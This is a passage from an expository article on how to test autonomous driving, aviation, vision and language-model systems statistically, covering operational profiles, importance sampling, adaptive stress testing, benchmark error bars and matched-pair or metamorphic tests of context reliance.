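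The result depends on where the 99 per cent comes from. Retraining can change any of a network's answers, so an assessor shouldn't assume an update is an improvement. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, made its cars behave worse around school buses. Rerunning stored scenes on both versions is one way to support the claim, but it compares them only on situations that someone has stored.

### Context that nobody listed

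All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the situations the system will meet in use. A modelled profile contains only the features someone thought to describe. For example, the detector misses 3.9 per cent of pedestrians in rain at night, mostly those with dark coats and umbrellas. If the profile omits umbrellas and clothing, and the simulator gives everyone a light jacket, the measured miss rate will be about 1 per cent. A million more scenes would make that figure more precise but would not correct it.

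Wiesbrock points out gaps of this kind in his own railway model. For example, its cars do not slow down as they approach a level crossing, because he left out all links between moving objects to keep the model simple. He recommends showing sample scenes to future users so that they can notice what is missing. This should catch omissions that look odd to people, such as cars that never brake, but it is less likely to reveal a missing feature that affects the network but that people ignore.

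We can put a limit on the damage. Let $q$ be the share of real use that the profile leaves out, and suppose the tests have shown that the failure rate on the rest is at most $p$. In the worst case, the system fails every time in the missing part, so:

$$\theta \le (1-q)\,p + q$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and one scenario in 1,000 is missing from the profile, the limit on the failure rate almost doubles, to 0.002. Most systems will do better than this, because they handle many unlisted situations well. But to rule out the worst case for road deaths, engineers would need to know that their profile leaves out less than about one mile in 100 million, and they can't learn that by sampling from the profile.

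### Sampling from recorded use

Testers can avoid modelling by drawing scenes at random from recordings of real journeys. The recordings contain umbrellas, dark coats and advertisements on buses about as often as they occurred, whether or not anyone listed them. This is a major advantage over a modelled profile. The main drawbacks are that people have to work out the right response to each scene and that the recordings show only past conditions.

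A fleet that stays off freeways records no freeway scenes, and one that drives only in summer records no snow. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much old evidence is worth when the season changes. In its hypothetical example, difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous for the car. Yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, so evidence can lose most of its value even when conditions seem to have become easier.

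Recordings are also better for testing what a car perceives than what it does. If new software brakes where the old software did not, the recorded traffic behind it does not react. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related problem with a safety monitor that can overrule the car. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the record doesn't show whether there would have been one otherwise, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done. The paper also shows that a log that counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

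Both kinds of sampling can also miss rare situations. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, a random sample of 2,995 has only a 26 per cent chance of containing it. Testers can instead draw rare situations more often than they occur and give them less weight in the result, a technique called importance sampling.

### Error bars for language models

A benchmark for language models is also a sample, although people often quote its score as if it were exact. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent on the 175 medical questions that needed an image, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. It could easily have scored 62 or 70 on another 175 questions of the same kind.

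The margin is often larger than it looks, because many evaluations ask each question several times. Ten answers to one question are not ten independent tests, since a model that finds the question hard will probably get most of them wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction from survey research. With $m$ answers per question, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of:

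$$1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 questions, ten answers each and $\rho = 0.8$, the factor is 8.2, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 122 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each question first and calculate the error from those averages, as *GYROval* does, following a 2024 paper by Miller. The same correction matters for driving, where 1,000 video frames from one journey amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent scenes.

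*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reports that correct error bars can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. It also reanalyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For those pairs, a buyer would have had little reason to expect the higher-ranked model to do better on new questions of the same kind.

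Even a correct error bar accounts only for chance in which questions were selected for the benchmark. It does not account for how those questions differ from the ones people will ask, and benchmarks rarely include questions in proportion to real use. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will misread its scans would have to draw a random sample from its own patients' scans, including blurred ones and those that failed to upload.

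## How can tests reach rare and dangerous scenarios?

A random sample of driving is mostly uneventful. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes how the events that determine whether a system is safe occur so seldom that most data contain almost no information about them. Medical diagnosis has the same problem with rare diseases. For cars, the problem grows as the software improves, because crashes become even rarer.

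Testers can actively search for failures, usually in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three aims in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. As in scenario sampling, $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails in scenario $x$, and $Op(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in real use. *Falsification* means finding any scenario with $f(x) = 1$. *Most-likely-failure analysis* means finding the failure with the highest $Op(x)$. *Failure-probability estimation* means estimating $\theta$, the overall failure rate.

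Falsification can refute a claim that a system never fails, but nobody makes that claim about a car. An oncoming driver can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment, so a thorough search will always find a crash that no car could avoid. Finding the most likely failure is more informative, but it doesn't give the total risk. A thousand different failures that each happen once in a billion drives together happen 100 times as often as a single failure that happens once in 100 million drives.

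### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total. Testers draw scenarios from an altered profile $q(x)$, in which dangerous situations are common, and correct for the change by weighting each result:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i)$$

Suppose a loose wheel rolls across the road once in 100,000 drives. Testers put one in a tenth of their simulated drives, which is 10,000 times too often, so each of those results gets a weight of 0.0001. If 10,000 simulated drives give 50 crashes, all in drives with a wheel, the estimated crash rate is:

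$$\frac{50 \times 0.0001}{10{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is 5 crashes in 10 million drives. Plain sampling would produce one crash in about two million drives on average, and would need 100 million drives to produce the roughly 50 crashes required for similar precision.

The estimate of 5 in 10 million depends on every crash having happened in a drive with a loose wheel. Each of the 9,000 ordinary drives has a weight of about 1.1, so one crash among them would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 9,000. With no crashes in those drives, the testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an ordinary crash rate above about 1 in 3,000. The calculation therefore gives a good estimate of the risk from loose wheels, but not of the total risk unless the testers have other grounds for thinking that the car hardly ever crashes when there is no loose wheel.

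The estimate is right on average only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every failure that can happen. The best possible $q$ would produce only failures, in proportion to how often they occur, but choosing it would require already knowing the quantity being estimated, so researchers try to approximate it. In *Flow to Rare Events*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a network to generate risky manoeuvres by the surrounding traffic. They needed 86.1 per cent fewer tests than plain sampling would take to estimate the collision rate when one car follows another.

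Importance sampling is much harder for long drives with many vehicles. If each vehicle makes a choice every tenth of a second, 30 seconds of driving contain 300 choices per vehicle, and the weight of the drive is the product of 300 ratios. The weight would be about 0.0000002 if every ratio were 0.95, and over two million if every ratio were 1.05. A few drives with huge weights can then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most importance sampling for driving covers only short scenes with few other road users.

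### Rewarding plausible failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. A search algorithm controls the random parts of the simulation, such as the wind or what other people do, and receives a reward that depends on how the simulation ends. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the total reward as:

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the system fails} \\ -d & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

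Here $x_t$ is the event the algorithm chooses at step $t$, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in the current state $s_t$. An event with a probability of one in ten lowers the reward by 2.3 points, and a one-in-a-thousand event lowers it by 6.9. $R_E$ is a fixed bonus for a failure. The *miss distance* $d$ measures how far the system was from failing, so the algorithm can distinguish near misses from uneventful runs and build on the near misses. Once the algorithm has found a failure, it can increase its reward only by finding a more probable one.

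Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a near-collision as a failure, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found failures in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to react, so one began its climb from below the other. Plain sampling found no failures in the same computing time.

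The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the researchers started each search from positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the algorithm then searched for one. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to driving and to language models, and that such methods give no guarantees.

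The searches with three aircraft found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, some of which revealed a design fault. Because the systems coordinate in pairs, all three aircraft could receive conflicting messages, and the system then gave them all the same instruction. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it. The algorithm found it without any guidance towards it, which is good evidence that the search can find real problems.

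The method can also compare two versions of a system by rewarding the algorithm when one version fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS, the system it was due to replace, did not. The reverse search, for paths on which only TCAS had a near-collision, found 39. This method would suit regression testing because it looks for new failures instead of rerunning stored cases.

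### Traffic that learns when to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) made importance sampling work for longer drives. Their test car drives among simulated vehicles that nearly always behave as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, a trained network sets the probability that one of these vehicles makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The vehicles' natural behaviour multiplies the importance weight by 1, so the weight stays manageable.

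The network that controls the traffic has to learn from crashes, so it also faces the curse of rarity. Most simulated moments don't lead to a crash and only add noise to the training. Liu and Feng show that if one moment in a million is informative, training on every moment makes the variance of the training signal at least a million times larger than training on the informative ones alone. This assumes that the signal is typically as strong in the uninformative moments as in the informative ones.

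Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the moments when no crash was about to happen and joined up the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan test centre involved in the work, gives a driver running a red light as an example of what remains. In one experiment, the researchers deleted 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A network trained on the remainder learned to make the test car crash, while one trained on all the time steps did not.

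The table shows how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Setting | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
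| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The last two rows cover tests of a real car running open-source driving software on an otherwise empty track, while a computer added virtual traffic. Nobody could drive 25 million tests on a track, so the plain-sampling figures in those rows must be calculations.

Feng and colleagues checked the method directly on the simulated highway. In 234 million plain drives, the car crashed at a rate of 1.58 per 10 million. With the trained traffic, it crashed in 0.32 per cent of drives, and after weighting, the results agreed with those from the plain drives within the precision of the test. This supports the method's estimate of the overall crash rate. The comparison also covered types of crash, but the plain drives produced only about 37 crashes, too few to check each type closely.

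*TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator that follows on from this work, can also produce chains of unlikely events, such as one driver's mistake followed by another's. Because the traffic reacts to the car under test, two cars with different software can fail in different ways, and a fixed list of scenarios might not reveal these failures.

### Finding the same failure again

Falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, rather than find different kinds, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). The comparison of ACAS X with its predecessor partly shows this, since the 28 near-collisions came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting positions.

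This wastes time for someone repairing a system, but it is dangerous for someone estimating risk. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove this with a simple case in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. To adapt their case to wind, suppose sideways gusts follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a car leaves its lane if a gust from the left exceeds 4 standard deviations or a gust from the right exceeds 3. The testers know only about the danger from the left, so they draw gusts from a bell curve centred on 4 standard deviations from the left and weight the results correctly.

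Their estimate will settle at about 3 failures in 100,000, which is correct for gusts from the left. The true total is about 138 in 100,000, more than 40 times as high. The formula is still correct on average, because a gust from the right strong enough to cause a failure would have a weight of about 500 million or more. But such a gust turns up about once in a trillion samples, so the testers will never see one. Their margin of error will also look small, because it depends on how much the results vary, and all their results come from the same kind of failure.

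Delecki and colleagues try to sample every kind of failure. Their method learns which disturbances are dangerous in each state of the system, and during training it gives partial credit for near misses. In one test, a controller keeps upright a pendulum that can fall to either side. The trained method produced falls on both sides, whereas 200 plain samples contained none. On four test systems, it estimated the failure rate more accurately than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

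Tests can still miss rare failures, so Arief and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They first train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, and possibly some safe cases, and then estimate how often a scenario falls inside it. A poor classifier makes the limit too high, which errs on the safe side.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is reasonable for gusts of wind, but much less so for a recognition network, which might miss a pedestrian in light rain and detect the same pedestrian in heavy rain.

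### Where the probabilities come from

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing require an estimate of how likely each event is. Testers usually get this estimate from traffic recordings, but these contain few of the reckless manoeuvres that matter most. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, make up for the missing data with a model of how drivers choose manoeuvres.

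Sarkar and Czarnecki's model describes a driver about to change lanes in front of the test car. The model assigns a number to each of the driver's three concerns, which are the gap between the cars, the time left before a collision and making progress. A high positive number means the driver nearly always acts on the concern, zero means the driver ignores it, and a negative number means the driver tends to do the opposite. The signs of the three numbers alone give eight types of driver, including one who cuts in fast and close. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted the model to recorded lane changes and could then generate new situations. Their sampling method was roughly 10,000 times faster than plain sampling, and it shows which type of driving leads to the crashes.

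The model still has to extrapolate from ordinary drivers to reckless ones, and running more simulations cannot show whether it does this correctly. If a loose wheel really crosses the road once in 10,000 drives, the true risk in the earlier example is ten times the estimate. It therefore helps to report the crash rate separately from the frequency of loose wheels. The tests show that the car crashes in about 5 per cent of drives with a loose wheel, while the frequency comes from traffic records. Someone with better records can then correct the frequency without repeating the tests.

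### What the simulator leaves out

A search can change only what the simulator contains. The ACAS X simulator left out the early warnings that real pilots get about nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues judged that some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found were even rarer than their model implied. Simulated pilots could also turn the wrong way while "reacting" to an instruction, which real pilots do not normally do. Experts could recognise and discount these artefacts, but a failure that the simulator cannot produce is harder to notice.

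Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather. Their study therefore mainly tests how a car responds to traffic, and to a lesser extent whether it recognises what it sees. A search can't reveal that a detector has trouble with umbrellas if the simulator doesn't include umbrellas.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in a picture taken from an approaching aircraft. A simulator drew the runway from any chosen distance and angle of approach, and the network either detected it or didn't. After each round, a statistical model predicted where the network would fail. The method then tested where this model was least certain, along the edges of the predicted failure regions, and inside those regions that an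 aircraft was most likely to enter.

The resulting method serves all three of Corso and colleagues' aims and needs far fewer tests than plain sampling. The researchers were using it to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method covers every combination of distance and angle, so testers are less likely to overlook a whole group of failures, but this coverage is feasible partly because there are only two variables. The map it produces shows where the network fails on the simulator's runway. Testing the effects of standing water or a nearby road that resembles a runway would require additional variables.

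*Learned world simulators* try to supply the missing detail. Instead of drawing a scene from a list of objects, a network trained on video generates what the car's sensors would record next. Unlike a recording, the simulation can run in a *closed loop*, where the car's actions change what it sees. Waymo (2026) showed a simulator of this kind that produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture. The simulator builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and Waymo says it can explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet", as quoted in The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. In November 2026, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* described feeding generated scenes to Xiaomi's own driving software in a closed loop. The model can produce seven camera views for up to 45 seconds.

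These simulators can present a car with far more than umbrellas, but convincing video may not be accurate test data. A generated pedestrian could look perfect to a person and still lack a feature that the detector relies on, or have one that no real pedestrian has. The Xiaomi paper compares its model with others on video quality. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the field as still moving from judging video quality to judging the driving decisions that the video supports.

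A generated tornado also has no known probability. Importance sampling needs both $Op(x)$ and $q(x)$, and a written request for a tornado provides neither, so for now these simulators are better suited to falsification than to estimating risk. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports closed-loop results for a driving model in four kinds of rare event. Two versions trained on extra rare-event data crashed in 12.5 per cent of the tests at complex intersections and in none of the tests with cyclists, unusual vehicles or roadworks. Engineers can use these results to decide where to look next, but not to estimate how often the model would crash on the road.

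Some evidence suggests that generated scenes contain useful detail. *M4World* (2026) adapted a simulator using a few clips of a truck carrying trees, then generated more such trucks in varied conditions. Training on the generated clips helped a detector find these trucks without making it worse at detecting ordinary objects. Because the method needed footage of the truck to start with, it is better at producing more examples of known rare cases than at discovering new ones.

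Testers can check a simulator more directly by rebuilding recorded scenes in it and running the same detector on both versions. They need to compare which pedestrians the detector misses, as well as how many. If it misses 40 in the recordings and 40 in the simulation, but they are mostly different pedestrians, the detector is responding to something that the simulator gets wrong. The failures that a search finds in the simulator may then not be the ones that happen on the road.

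## How can a tester learn which context the system relies on?

Suppose a detector misses more pedestrians with umbrellas than without. The umbrellas may be the cause, but people mostly carry them in rain and poor light, and either of those could be the cause instead. Engineers who don't know the cause can't predict how well the detector will recognise someone carrying a parasol on a sunny day.

### Three types of stress test

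D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of stress test. In a *stratified* test, testers split the results of an ordinary test by some feature, such as whether the pedestrian has an umbrella. In a *shifted* test, they run the system on a population that differs from the training data, such as scenes from another city. In a *contrastive* test, they compare the system's outputs on *matched pairs* of inputs that differ in one respect.

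Stratified results come from real, unaltered inputs, so they show how well the system works for each group. But testers need to know which group each input belongs to, and small groups give unreliable scores. When D'Amour and colleagues split the results of a network for diagnosing skin conditions by skin type, one of the darker types had only 109 images, too few for a reliable estimate. Also, because umbrellas and rain tend to appear together, splitting results by whether an umbrella is present cannot show which of the two the system relies on.

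A shifted test captures every difference between two populations at once, including differences that nobody listed. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 versions of a formula that predicts the pressure inside a person's eye, partly from their genes. The versions used different genetic markers drawn from the same groups of closely related markers, and all worked about equally well for British people. For people of other backgrounds, the results varied far more, and a version's rank was only weakly correlated with its rank among British people (0.14). The British results were therefore a poor basis for choosing a formula for everyone, but the test did not show which markers caused the variation.

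Testers can isolate a cause by comparing two versions of a scene that differ in only one respect. If the detector loses a pedestrian when testers add an umbrella, the cause is the umbrella, or possibly the editing. The comparison tests only that change and doesn't show how often people carry umbrellas.

### What pairing adds to two scores

In an invented example, testers photograph each of 1,000 objects in a usual setting, such as a cow in a field, and in an unusual one, such as the same cow on a beach.

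| | Recognised in the unusual setting | Missed in the unusual setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognised in the usual setting** | 740 | 210 | 950 |
| **Missed in the usual setting** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy was 19 points lower in unusual settings, at 76 per cent compared with 95. The setting made a difference for 230 objects, of which the system got 210 right only in the usual setting and 20 right only in the unusual one. If unusual settings were no harder overall, these two counts should be about equal. *McNemar's test* calculates the probability that chance would produce a split this uneven, which here is practically zero.

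Pairing can also reveal much smaller effects. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six language models the same 60 medical cases in several formats. The models scored 81.8 per cent in one format and 84.4 per cent in another, with 720 answers in each. If the answers had come from two unrelated sets of cases, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. But the cases were the same, and in 675 of the 720 pairs the answers were both right or both wrong. Of the other 45 pairs, 32 were right only in the second format and 13 only in the first. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in 100. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because several answers concern the same case. A test that first averaged each model's repeated answers put the probability at about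 one in 43.

The 230 changes in the invented example are not a failure rate. If only 2 per cent of real settings are unusual, the system's accuracy in use is:

$$0.98 \times 95 + 0.02 \times 76 = 94.6$$

That is less than half a point below its score in usual settings, so a tester would hardly notice the weakness from scenario sampling. The matched pairs show it clearly, but a tester cannot get the 2 per cent figure from them.

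### Checking answers without knowing them

Matched pairs are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether two outputs are related as expected, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe these relations as substitutes for a test oracle. The simplest relation is invariance, where the output should stay the same, but others require a change. If the tester edits one pedestrian out of a street scene, the detector's count should fall by one or, if it had missed that pedestrian, stay the same.

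In one of D'Amour and colleagues' tests, a language model rated how similar two sentences were. Nobody can say exactly how similar "a woman is walking" is to "a doctor is walking", but replacing the woman with a man should make no difference:

$$s(\text{woman}, \text{doctor}) - s(\text{man}, \text{doctor}) = 0$$

The difference was often not zero and tended to follow the share of women in the job, as did the pronoun choices in their other test.

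Some other relations should not hold in every context. A pedestrian detector should usually give the same answer when the background changes. But if the new background is the side of a bus, the person has become part of an advertisement, and the answer should change. The camera in Ningbo failed because it did not make this distinction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that testers need to know the domain well to choose good relations.

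Without labels, the testers in the invented example would see at least 230 changed answers but could not tell the 210 losses from the 20 gains. They might also overlook the 30 objects that the system missed in both settings.

### Swapped backgrounds and a pasted elephant

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut the main object out of photographs in nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted it onto other backgrounds. One classifier got 96.2 per cent of the original photographs right and 76.3 per cent of those with a random background, a drop of almost 20 points. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which can also cause errors, so the researchers made a second set in which each object got a background from another photograph of the same category. The classifier got 82.3 per cent of these right. So only 6 points of the drop came from the background's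 category, and the rest came mostly from the editing.

For the classifiers in the study, the gap between the two edited sets ranged from 6 to 22 percentage points. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the object removed, classified 40 to 50 per cent of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. For 87.5 per cent of objects, at least one background made a classifier report the background's category instead of the object's. Each object was tested against many backgrounds, so this figure shows that most objects can be misclassified this way but doesn't measure how often they are.

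An object can also disturb how a system detects the things around it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room and moved it around. The detector often missed the elephant and once called it a chair. When the elephant was in some positions, the detector also no longer detected a cup or a book elsewhere in the room.

The researchers then moved pasted objects across 29 pictures and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after. By a fairly loose standard, the boxes failed to match in 20.6 per cent of positions. The figure fell to 4.5 per cent when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, so most, but not all, of the effect came from objects hiding one another, which is a problem for people too. Some of the pictures also contained combinations of objects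 that were not in the detector's training data, so the researchers tried copying an object to another place in the same picture. This also caused errors. For example, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control.

These detectors and classifiers are now old. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models, including several newer designs. For each background, they ranked 1,000 categories by how closely related they were to the original object, then pasted in objects from across the ranking. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related objects than for the most related. Every picture in this comparison was a composite, so pasting alone cannot explain the difference. The difference also remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

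The researchers used ten trained classifiers to measure how related the objects were. When they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings instead, the decline did not appear in the same form. "Unrelated" here therefore means unrelated in the way that image classifiers group things, which a tester could not easily have predicted from the objects' names.

A network may have detected an object in an odd setting even when it gives the wrong answer. One network that Bersch and colleagues examined gave wrong answers for some pictures in which many small patches, taken separately, indicated the right object. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reports a similar result in three models that handle both text and images. Researchers could recover altered details of a picture from the models' internal state, although the answers did not reflect them.

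### Irrelevant details in medical advice

Testers of language models can change several details independently. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and asked OpenAI's health service how urgently each needed care. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to a doctor, and whether someone had offered false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or raised a false alarm. Four details with two options each give 16 versions of every case, or 960 in all. Each option appears equally often with every combination of the other details, so the researchers could measure each detail's effect separately.

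Only the remarks from other people had a significant effect. In borderline cases, where doctors considered either of two urgency levels acceptable, these remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. The system was relying on a detail it should probably have ignored, but 30 of the 32 shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable.

The result for race is inconclusive. The service underestimated the urgency for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients, a difference that chance could easily produce. The data are also compatible with a true difference of 14 percentage points in the same direction, or 8 in the opposite direction. A study with more cases would be needed to rule out an important effect.

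The study's most widely reported figure, that the service underestimated 51.6 per cent of emergencies, comes from 64 answers about four case descriptions, which covered only asthma and a complication of diabetes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each description to six other models. With the original exam-style instructions, which demanded one of four letters, the models underestimated 17 per cent of the emergencies. The rate was 21 per cent when the same facts came in a patient's own style but the models still had to choose a letter, and 50 per cent when they received the patient-style version and could reply freely.

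The format of a test is therefore part of the context a model responds to, and it also affects the scoring. The free replies that counted as failures typically advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a home test gave a bad result. The judges had to fit that advice into one of four categories and chose "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe. The study cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in how judges scored it, but it shows that a single format is a poor basis for a claim about how dangerous such a service is.

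Net scores can also hide changes in individual answers. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options in their 175 medical questions, GPT-5's score with the image rose from 66.3 to 70.9 per cent, a net gain of eight questions. The model might have corrected eight answers and made no new errors, or corrected 30 and made 22 new errors. The second result would suggest that it relied much more on the order of the options.

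### When a changed answer is right

The main objection to these tests is that using context is often what makes recognition good. Suppose a camera picks up a blurred, upright shape that could be a pedestrian or a bin. If each looks much the same wherever it stands, the odds are:

$$\frac{P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{shape, place})}{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{shape, place})} = \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{bin})} \times \frac{P(\text{pedestrian} \mid \text{place})}{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{place})}$$

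Suppose bins are twice as likely as pedestrians to produce this blur. On a crossing where pedestrians outnumber bins by ten to one, the odds are still five to one that the shape is a pedestrian. At a kerb where bins outnumber pedestrians by ten to one, the odds are twenty to one that it is a bin. A detector that gives different answers in the two places is using its evidence correctly, and a test that required the same answer would penalise it.

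With a clear view, the image alone might favour a pedestrian by 1,000 to one, and even at the kerb the odds would be 100 to one. So the system should rely less on context as the object becomes clearer, and testers can check this by varying the blur and the setting together. Xiao and colleagues call reliance on backgrounds "a nuanced question" because people also use them, especially when an object is blurry. But people can recognise the main object in most of the study's photographs, so the classifiers probably relied on backgrounds more than they needed to.

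Removing a system's reliance on context can make it less accurate in usual settings. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on the original photographs. If engineers retrained the system in the invented example to recognise 90 per cent of objects in any setting, it would gain 14 points in unusual settings and lose 5 in usual ones. Its overall accuracy would fall unless unusual settings made up more than about 26 per cent of real use. The engineers might still prefer the retrained system, because some errors matter more than others. People rarely walk on motorways, but failing to recognise someone who does could be fatal.

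A tester can judge whether a system relies on context too much by comparing its decisions with people's decisions on the same pairs. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains decisions by four language models and 36 medical students on 800 medical texts. The texts included altered versions of the same cases, and no student saw two versions of one case. When only the patient's gender or style of writing changed, the models' decisions changed more than the students' did. The students' decisions changed more when another model had turned the case into a conversation or a summary. Some of those changes may have been justified, since a summary can leave out or understate a symptom. The students are a rough baseline because they agreed with one another only moderately, and the models tested are now old.

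### Generating the variants

Testers can vary only the details they think of, and writing variants by hand takes a long time. A language model can produce thousands. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants. Six kinds of change, such as spelling mistakes and irrelevant sentences, should not affect the answer. A seventh makes the problem impossible to answer, and the model being tested should say so. Automatic checks rejected variants that changed the meaning by mistake. Golsefid sorted the changes into five levels, for most kinds by measuring how much the text had changed rather than by what she had requested.

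The stronger of the four models she tested coped well with rewording. All four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer anyway. They also lost at least a fifth of their normal accuracy at some level when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. The result for conflicting instructions is open to the same objection as the background tests. If a user adds an instruction to use a different operation, a model that follows it gets the original problem wrong but may be doing what the user asked.

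Testers need to check generated variants. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, a language model rewrote the 60 cases in a patient's style, and a doctor replaced eight of the rewrites because they had altered the content or the urgency. Four of the eight had made the case sound less urgent. Without the doctor's check, if a model had recommended less urgent care for those four cases, a tester might have concluded that the style had misled it.

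Test images are harder to produce. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that 120 of 135 generated pictures of unusual situations passed inspection for questions about colour, 80 of 158 for questions about the direction an object faces, and 110 of 302 for questions about the number of objects. Some of the rejected pictures were poor or ambiguous, but the results are also consistent with a tendency of image generators to return to familiar arrangements. A tester may therefore find that the unusual contexts they want are the hardest to generate.

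### Finding weak subgroups automatically

Testing more variants does not help if nobody thinks to vary the relevant feature, such as umbrellas. Testers can instead start from the system's errors and look for what they have in common. A program runs the system on a large labelled test set and records the network's internal numbers for each image. It then groups images with similar numbers and calculates the error rate in each group. People look through the groups with the highest error rates and try to name the shared feature. Because the groups come from the network's internal numbers, they can reflect similarities that people would not have considered.

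The group with the highest error rate may have it only by chance. Suppose a system gets 5 per cent of images wrong and the program forms 100 groups of 50 images. Even if every group is equally difficult, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one contains seven or more errors, an error rate of at least 14 per cent. Testers therefore need to collect new images with the suspected feature and measure the error rate again.

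In a simpler search, Xiao and colleagues ranked insect backgrounds by how often each made a network report an insect when the pasted object was something else. Most backgrounds rarely did, but the worst caused this error for up to 52 per cent of the objects. Bersch and colleagues looked at each background separately and found an opposite effect that the overall average had hidden. On a minority of backgrounds, more often those showing human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene.

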